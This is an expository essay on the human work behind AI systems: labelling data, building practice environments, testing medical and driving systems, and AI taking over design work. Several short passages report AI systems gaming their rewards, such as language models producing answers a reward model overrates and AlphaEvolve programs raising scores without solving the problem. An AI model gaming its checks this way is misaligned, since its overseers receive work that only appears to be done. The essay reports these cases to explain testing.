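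ImageNet, the photograph collection that gave the retinopathy detector its starting point, was the largest early project of this kind. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe searching the web for pictures in thousands of categories, then paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture showed the object. Several people checked each picture, and the team collected more votes for categories that caused more disagreement. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, said in a 2015 talk that almost 50,000 workers in 167 countries had sorted nearly a billion candidate pictures. The resulting collection held 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories.

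The workers only had to compare a picture with a definition rather than name the object, which would have required them to know thousands of categories, including many breeds of dog. Even so, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that about 6% of the labels in a widely used ImageNet test set were wrong.

### Data cascades

Small faults in data can cause large problems much later, after a system is in use. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) called these chains of problems "data cascades" in *"Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work"*. They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for fields such as health, farming and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade. Common causes included equipment that behaved differently outside the laboratory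 and developers who knew too little about the field. Data work also brought less prestige than building models, so people had little incentive to do it carefully.

The 92% figure applies to the people interviewed, not to AI projects in general, and the interviews took place before language models changed the industry. But the same mechanism is easy to find elsewhere. Thermometers on aircraft at cruising height read about 0.2°C too warm on average. When the number of aircraft reports rose sharply around 1999, this error affected temperatures in ERA-Interim, the predecessor of ERA5. A network trained on those records could have learned a warming that came partly from the thermometers. ERA5 reduces the problem by estimating a separate correction for each type of aircraft. Developing those corrections required people who understood both the instruments and the atmosphere.

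Although data work has low prestige, the largest companies now spend heavily on it. Forbes reported in 2026 that the six biggest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). But a small team building a crop-disease detector may still face the same problems as the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed.

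### How a system can beat its teachers

A system trained on human examples can become better than most people at a task if its trainers choose the examples selectively. Landgrebe and Smith mention self-driving cars, whose developers might prefer examples from mature women to those from teenage boys. If driving skill follows a bell curve, the best tenth of drivers are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a system that copied them perfectly would be better than about 96% of drivers. It still wouldn't be superhuman in the strict sense, because the best drivers in that group would be better than it.

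A majority vote of several doctors can be more accurate than any one of them. A network trained on such votes can therefore outperform each doctor, but it will also learn the mistakes that most of them share.

A system can go further if its labels don't come from human judgement of the same evidence. Landgrebe and Smith cite a network that found links between patterns in the retina and risk factors for heart disease. Someone had measured each patient's blood pressure separately, so doctors didn't have to see it in the photograph. AlphaFold's labels were also measurements. In these cases, people supply the measurements and decide to pair them with the inputs, so human skill at the task doesn't limit the system.

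Trainers of language models also exploit the fact that people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank several answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B was

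P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with answers in place of players. For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The language model then practised producing answers with high scores. This lets a few people's judgements guide a very large amount of practice, but the language model also learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly even though people don't want them.

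### Can a system make its own data?

Self-play removes the need for human games, but AlphaZero still practised inside a program that enforced the rules and determined the winner. This works for board games because the program reproduces the game exactly. A simulated road or kitchen only approximates a real one, and a robot trained in it may learn to exploit the differences.

AlphaFold's developers used synthetic data, meaning examples produced by an AI system or another program. They had a trained network predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins with no known structure and kept the predictions in which it was most confident. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network was considerably more accurate. It saw fewer related sequences for each protein than the first network had used, so it had to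 reach the same answer from less evidence. The method got more out of the laboratory data but did not replace it, because the predicted structures came from a network that had learned from the PDB and the sequences came from living things.

Repeating such a process without fresh data can erase rare cases. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. Each fitted curve has on average 99% of the variance of the one before, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 37% of the original, and very tall and very short people have largely disappeared. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found a related loss when they repeatedly trained language models on the output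 of earlier ones. Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the original data in the training set, as AlphaFold's developers did.

People can also add a checker, which supplies information that the model doesn't have. A model that solves a certain kind of mathematical problem 20% of the time will get at least one correct solution in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. If a program can identify a correct solution, the model can learn from it, even though no person wrote it. AlphaProof could learn from its own proofs this way because the program Lean checked them.

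The checker has to be very reliable when the problems are hard. Suppose a model is right only 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the new training examples are wrong. In mathematics, people have built checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer, but nobody has a comparable program for judging a business plan or a medical consultation.

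Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, so a system should keep learning from its own experience of the world. They have an interest in this argument because they founded a company to build such systems. AlphaFold's results show that their claim is too sweeping, though they have a point about tasks for which nobody can write an accurate simulator or checker. Learning directly from the world would reduce the need for human examples, but someone would still have to give the system a body or a connection to the world, and a measure of success.

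### Practice environments for language models

Much of the human work on language models has moved from writing examples to building environments where the models can practise. One might contain a copy of an online shop, an instruction to return a jacket bought in May, and a program that checks the shop's records afterwards to see whether the right return went through. The model tries the task many times and earns a reward when it succeeds. People don't need to demonstrate the correct clicks, but they do have to build the shop, invent realistic tasks and write a test that the model can't pass by cheating. If the test checks only for a refund, for instance, the model may learn to refund the wrong item.

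AI companies buy many of these environments from specialist firms. TechCrunch (2025), in *Silicon Valley Bets Big on "Environments" to Train AI Agents*, cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories is an estimate of actual spending, but it covers data-labelling firms' services in general. EconoTimes found no separate figure for environments, although some American firms sell them to Chinese laboratories.

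Where no program can judge the result, companies hire experts. A lawyer might list the points that a good contract review should cover, with marks for each, and another model can then use the list to grade thousands of attempts. Each judgement needs fewer people than it did for ImageNet, but they have to know much more. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit these experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, at an average of more than $85 an hour, according to press reports of its fundraising.

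Taken at face value, those figures imply fewer than 18,000 hours of work a day, or about 35 minutes per contractor, so most of the 30,000 must have worked little or not at all on a given day. The total equals roughly 2,200 people working eight hours each, which is still a large workforce for one supplier. Many of the contractors were doctors, lawyers and other professionals teaching models to do parts of their own jobs.

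## How people check that a system works

Whoever builds a practice environment has to write a test that a model can't pass by cheating. Deciding whether a finished system is fit for use is harder. The computer scientist Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, describes a system at work as

y = C[S](x)

where S is the system, x is the input, y is the result, and C is the context, meaning everything around the system that affects the result. For a retinopathy detector, the context includes the camera, the nurse who takes the photograph and the clinic's internet connection. A separate criterion, P(x, y), determines whether the result counts as a success. A good score can mislead if the test inputs share the training data's quirks, if P measures the wrong thing, or if the test leaves out part of C.

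Engineers can prove that some conventional programs meet their specification for every possible input. Sifakis argues that neural networks are too complicated for this, so people can only test them by running them and observing the results. Researchers have proved limited facts about small networks. But nobody could prove that a network recognises every diseased eye, because nobody has defined exactly how a diseased eye looks in a photograph. The cost of this testing depends on the task.

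### Testing a chess program

The chess program Stockfish improves through many small changes, most of which add only an Elo point or two. Nobody could notice such a gain in a few games, so volunteers lend their computers to play thousands of games between the new version and the old one. The rules of chess determine the result of each game.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how the server decides when to stop, using a version of the sequential probability ratio test. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change adds nothing (H₀) and that it adds two Elo points (H₁). As each result xᵢ arrives, the server updates a running total:

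LLR = Σ ln [P(xᵢ | H₁) / P(xᵢ | H₀)]

A result raises the total if it is more likely under H₁ than under H₀, and lowers it if it is less likely. The change passes if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and fails if it reaches −2.94. With these limits, a worthless change has about a 5% chance of passing, and a change worth two points has about a 5% chance of failing.

In a simplified version without draws, the new program wins 50.29% of games under H₁ and 50% under H₀. Each win adds about 0.0057 to the total, and each loss subtracts slightly more. A change really worth two points needs about 160,000 games on average. If it passed after that many, it would have only about 970 more wins than losses. A change worth five points would usually pass after about 45,000 games.

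A test with a fixed number of games would need about 327,000 games to achieve the same error rates. The sequential test accounts for repeated checking of the results. If developers instead tried to save games by running an ordinary significance test after every game and stopping at the first good result, a worthless change would have many chances to pass by luck.

The testing system, Fishtest, also scores games in pairs. Each program plays the same opening once as White and once as Black, so an opening that strongly favours White tends to give each program one win. Scoring the two games together removes much of this noise, so a test needs fewer games.

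Stockfish's developers test a change in fast games first and then in slower ones. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the two hypotheses as a gain of 0 or 2 rating points in fast games, and 0.5 or 2.5 in slow ones. A change that adds no strength has at most about a 5% chance of passing each stage, or one in 400 of passing both. For a change that only simplifies the program, the hypotheses are −1.75 and 0.25, so it can pass without making Stockfish stronger.

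These tests show only that the new version beats the old one. If both misjudge the same rare position, the mistake may never show up in their games, as happened when copies of KataGo played each other. But few other fields can check a small improvement so easily.

### A blind test for protein structures

No set of rules can determine whether a predicted protein structure is correct, so researchers check predictions against laboratory measurements. CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy, has done this every two years since 1994, using unpublished measurements. Laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or soon will, give the organisers its amino acid sequence. Teams submit their predictions before the structure is published, and independent assessors score them.

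The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60% within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores about 84. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

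The secrecy matters because developers who know the answers can tune a system to them, even without meaning to. CASP gets its answers with little extra work, since the laboratories were doing the experiments anyway. However, each structure can serve as a blind test only once, and a secret structure may closely resemble a published one. CASP's assessors therefore group proteins by how much known structures help in predicting them. A high score on the hardest group is the best evidence that a program can predict unfamiliar shapes.

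### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In medicine, testing a system on held-out images from the developers' own collection shows whether it has memorised particular patients, but can miss a shortcut that works at all the hospitals that supplied the images. External validation, which tests the system on data or at sites not used in its development, is more likely to expose such a shortcut.

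Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

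A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the first figure came from the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai's images (about 34%) and the NIH's (1.2%). Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

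That figure is the share of pairs the rule ranks correctly when each pair has one patient with pneumonia and one without, picked at random from the combined test set. In about 74% of pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both patients come from the same site, and a coin toss gets half of those pairs right. The total is about 86%.

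The network could have used this rule because the images contain clues to where they came from. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions were enough on their own.

To test whether such clues caused the drop, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites:

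| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC at the same two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both sites | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The results were similar when the NIH had most of the cases. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that a model can score well on an internal test by learning the wrong skill.

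External validation can also miss flaws. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so the tube appears in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. A network that relied on the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

Even a detector that doesn't rely on shortcuts needs checking against local conditions. In the retinopathy detector's American test, where 7.8% of images showed referable disease, about 56% of the people it referred needed a specialist. At a clinic where only 1% of patients had the disease, 13% of the people it referred would need one, even if the detector were just as accurate.

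### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a program that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version before anyone had published an independent evaluation of it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Its AUC was 0.63, while the product's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

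Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which a researcher on the study called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* explains a more serious problem. An alarm is useful only if it alerts doctors to something they don't already suspect, but the program had learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports a later study in which the program did no better than a coin toss when it had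 only the data from before a patient's tests or treatment.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on its own records. It outperformed the first version at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But the results varied widely:

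| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own check before relying on the program. They also warn about false alarms, since staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the program saves lives.

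### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's retinopathy detector had done well in several accuracy tests before nurses in Thailand began using it. One of those tests, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, used 25,326 photographs from the country's national screening programme. All were clear enough to grade, so the test did not cover the first step in a clinic, which is taking a clear photograph.

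For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The detector was designed to reject poor photographs to reduce the risk of mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and that the detector rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

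If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all photographs. Rejecting the 20% may still be the safest choice, but those patients have to travel or miss work, and the 95% accuracy figure doesn't include them.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that, as part of the remedy, eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside medical records, so that fewer patients made unnecessary trips. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The detector, which had caused so much trouble in the clinics, caught 91.4% of cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and had about the same rate of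 false alarms.

General-purpose models can also perform worse in use than in tests. Chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy when researchers gave them the facts directly, but with less than 35% when members of the public described the case in conversation, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The fairest test of whether a system improves care is to assign patients at random to care with or without it. Random assignment spreads differences between patients evenly across the two groups, including differences nobody has thought of. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has not been tested in a randomized trial, but AI for breast cancer screening has.

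The MASAI trial in Sweden enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

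The team had decided in advance to accept AI if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%, and the top of the interval, 1.18, is just below that limit. This shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse by this measure, but not that it is better, because the interval includes 1. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduced these diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the reduction could easily be due to chance.

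The evidence for other benefits is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 or so would presumably have appeared at the next screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The next screening rounds should help show how many of each there were.

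MASAI took nearly five years from the first patient to the final results. It covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. Other countries may want their own evidence. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported on another major trial in November.

### Updating an approved device

A company can release several new versions of its software in the time a trial takes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan".

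The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will retrain and test the system, what results an update must achieve and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company doesn't have to apply again before releasing updates that follow it. For example, a plan for a retinopathy detector might let the company add support for a new camera, as long as the detector still catches a stated share of cases in photographs from that camera. The company couldn't use the plan to turn the detector into a test for glaucoma, because that would be a new use.

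These plans reduce paperwork more than testing, since each update still has to pass the plan's tests. They also cover only changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to serve older patients, the same software may perform differently, so someone has to keep checking the results. When Google ran its mammography system at 12 London screening sites, researchers monitored the images for distribution shift and adjusted the threshold for recalling patients to suit local conditions, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

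### Loosening supervision in Utah

A regulator can also let a system start work under close supervision, then relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

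If a system makes a serious error with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after n cases without a serious error, roughly 3/n. After 100 such prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500, it could be 0.6%, or one in 170. An error rate of one in 170 may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

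The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the system doesn't change. The physician checks a weekly sample partly in case later patients differ, but a small sample detects problems slowly. If the error rate rose to 2% and the physician checked 20 cases a week, the chance of seeing an error in any given week would be only 33%. If the model were updated or the list of drugs grew, the physician would have good reason to check every prescription again.

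### Driverless taxis, one city at a time

Regulators approve driverless taxis for an operational design domain, a stated set of places and conditions such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. In 2021, California allowed the company Cruise to run driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and in nothing worse than light rain or fog. Such limits make checking manageable, because nobody has to show that the car can drive everywhere.

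Regulators can also withdraw approval. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not when a person is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, has much better evidence of safety. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. By September 2025, Waymo had reported about 90% fewer of these crashes over 127 million miles.

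Deaths are much rarer still, at about 1.09 per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. By the same reasoning as for the acne prescriptions, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Those miles would also have to come from similar software on similar roads, because driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles provides little evidence of how a system handles snow.

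The safety figures cover the cars together with the people who support them. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can request help from a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a path but doesn't steer. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time, for about 3,000 cars. That works only if few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, so many cars requested confirmation at the same time and some blocked streets while they waited. Testing a single car at a dark traffic light would not have revealed this problem.

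Much of the evidence about how a car brakes or recognises a cyclist in one city also applies in the next, so a company with a long record can reasonably do less of that testing each time. It still needs to check how the car handles local rules, weather and emergency services. Waymo usually starts in a new city with specialists behind the wheel, then carries its own employees in driverless cars before opening the service to the public. Even so, its cars in Austin repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to correct this. The problem had not shown up in injury statistics because nobody had been hurt.

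## Whether AI can take over the human share

Waymo's cars drive without a person at the wheel, but people chose the streets, built the software and still ride along when the company enters a new city. Cases like this suggest an argument that narrow AI will always depend on people:

1. Before a narrow system is of any use, someone or something has to choose its task and measure of success, build it, supply its experience, and check it in the settings where it will work.
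2. A narrow system cannot do all this for itself.
3. So something outside the system has to do it.
4. So people have to do it.

The first three steps hold up well. AlphaZero produced its own practice games, but only inside a program that enforced the rules, and people decided that chess was worth learning. The fourth step requires the further premise that only people can do these jobs. A program that only designs neural networks is narrow, but if it designs a good chess player, that player doesn't need a human designer.

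People must have built the designing program, or whatever built it, because the chain has to start somewhere. But this shows only that people had to contribute once. AI remains dependent on people only if they have to keep contributing, and that depends on which of these jobs AI systems can now do.

### Searching for a network's structure

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le, researchers at Google, handed the choice of a network's structure to another network. They trained this "controller" network, which generated designs one setting at a time. A program built each design and trained it to classify small photographs, and the design's accuracy on held-back photographs became the controller's reward. The search went through 12,800 designs, with up to 800 in training at once. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, slightly fewer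 than the best comparable human design.

For each layer, the controller chose a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ for a network of 15 layers. All of these networks were stacks of convolutional layers, because people had already decided on convolution. Li and Talwalkar later found, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), that a well-run random search of such predefined options did about as well as the leading search methods, so much of the credit belonged to the people who chose the options.

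The AutoML-Zero project (2020) widened the search to algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, and it rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. People still supplied the images, the labels and the measure used to score the algorithms.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

The learning rule, which turns experience into changes in a network's parameters, is a deeper part of the design. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) observed that researchers had found such rules "manually through years of research", and called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts.

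Five years later, a team with several of the same members had a much stronger result. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents play games, and a second network looks at what happened and sets targets for the agents' outputs. The agents adjust their parameters to come closer to those targets, so the second network is their learning rule. The outer loop improves the rule itself:

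η ← η + β∇J(η)

Here η stands for the second network's parameters, β is the step size, and J(η) is the reward that agents earn after learning under the rule. The agents also produce numbers with no assigned meaning, and the outer loop determines what they are used for. Some of these numbers turned out to predict large rewards, and others predicted how undecided the agent would soon be between its actions.

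The team discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, gives its human-normalised score on those games as 13.86, or 1,386%. This score was higher than those of the rules people had designed. It averages the middle half of the results, so a few very high scores cannot inflate it. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it, and a version discovered on a more varied set of environments performed even better.

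So a machine did a job that researchers had worked on for decades. People still supplied the games and their scoring, and decided that a good learning rule is one that leads to high scores. They also fixed the general form of the rule and designed the networks. Each agent trained with the rule still has to learn its own game, so better learning rules alone do not make the agents less narrow.

### AlphaEvolve

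Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies language models to a much wider range of design problems. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?" The user describes a problem, supplies a starting program, and writes an evaluation function that scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks a program from its database, has a language model propose a change, runs the new version and stores it with its score.

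AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. The reduction compounds for larger matrices, because each can be treated as a 4 × 4 arrangement of smaller ones. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which have five such levels, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10%, fewer multiplications than Strassen's. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

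It also sped up the training of the language models it runs on. According to Google Cloud, it made one important piece of code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI was therefore already speeding up its own development in 2025, though a 1% saving would have to recur about 70 times to halve the training time.

The evaluation function is the main thing people have to supply. Novikov and colleagues excluded any problem that needs experiments by hand, because a program has to score thousands of candidates. They also found that results for some matrix sizes improved when they put their own ideas into the starting program.

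Writing a good evaluation function is hard, even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They often worked out what they wanted only after seeing results. Earlier trials inside the company had also produced programs that raised their scores without solving the problem, for instance by returning the wrong type of data, which the evaluation function scored incorrectly. Those trials included the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did better on it when asked for a program that searches for arrangements than when asked for the arrangement itself.

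AI has begun to take over this work too. In the version the mathematicians used, an assistant drafts the description, starting program and evaluation function from a plain request, and another model looks for known ways to cheat the score. The drafts were sometimes wrong at first, so the mathematicians tested and corrected them. Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that experts should steer such systems closely. But they built the interface for expert steering, and nobody ran the same problems without it, so the study is better evidence of how people contribute than of whether their contribution is necessary.

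### Choosing experiments

In 2024, OpenAI tested AI agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. The best agent earned a medal in 16.9% of them. By October 2026, AI models were competing with professional AI researchers on a harder part of the job, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight problems like those AI laboratories work on, such as selecting pre-training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested could describe experiments but not program them. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code for everyone, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google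 DeepMind took part under the same limits, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt set the standard.

The main measure is

compute multiplier = (expert's computing time) / (model's computing time)

where both times are those needed to reach the same score, the one at which the weaker attempt ended. If the expert needed all 40 hours for a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

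With 24 experts and eight problems, the standard for each problem is the best of about three people, so the result is superhuman only in a weak sense. The average also hides differences between problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers often differed enormously. A model that was ten times as efficient as the experts on half the problems and half as efficient on the rest would average 2.2. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, a doubling about every three months since December 2025, than in any one model's figure.

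Claude Fable 5.1 was still more likely than the strongest experts to mistake luck for progress, because it rarely checked how much scores varied by chance. The experts began by repeating an experiment to measure this variation, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality. None contained a component new to the published literature, but neither did any of the experts' entries, so this result doesn't establish a limit on what AI can invent. About 92% of the experts' entries tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, and the other 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

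People supplied everything around the experiments, spending about 30 hours on each problem. They wrote the rules and the scoring code, provided the data, and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems to see how much it mattered, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. When the scoring was hidden, the models built their own tests in almost every run. They can therefore do some of the work of measuring success, though apparently not as well as a person.

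### Choosing the question

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the ability to decide which problems are worth solving. Two other tests from 2026 suggest that models are weaker at this.

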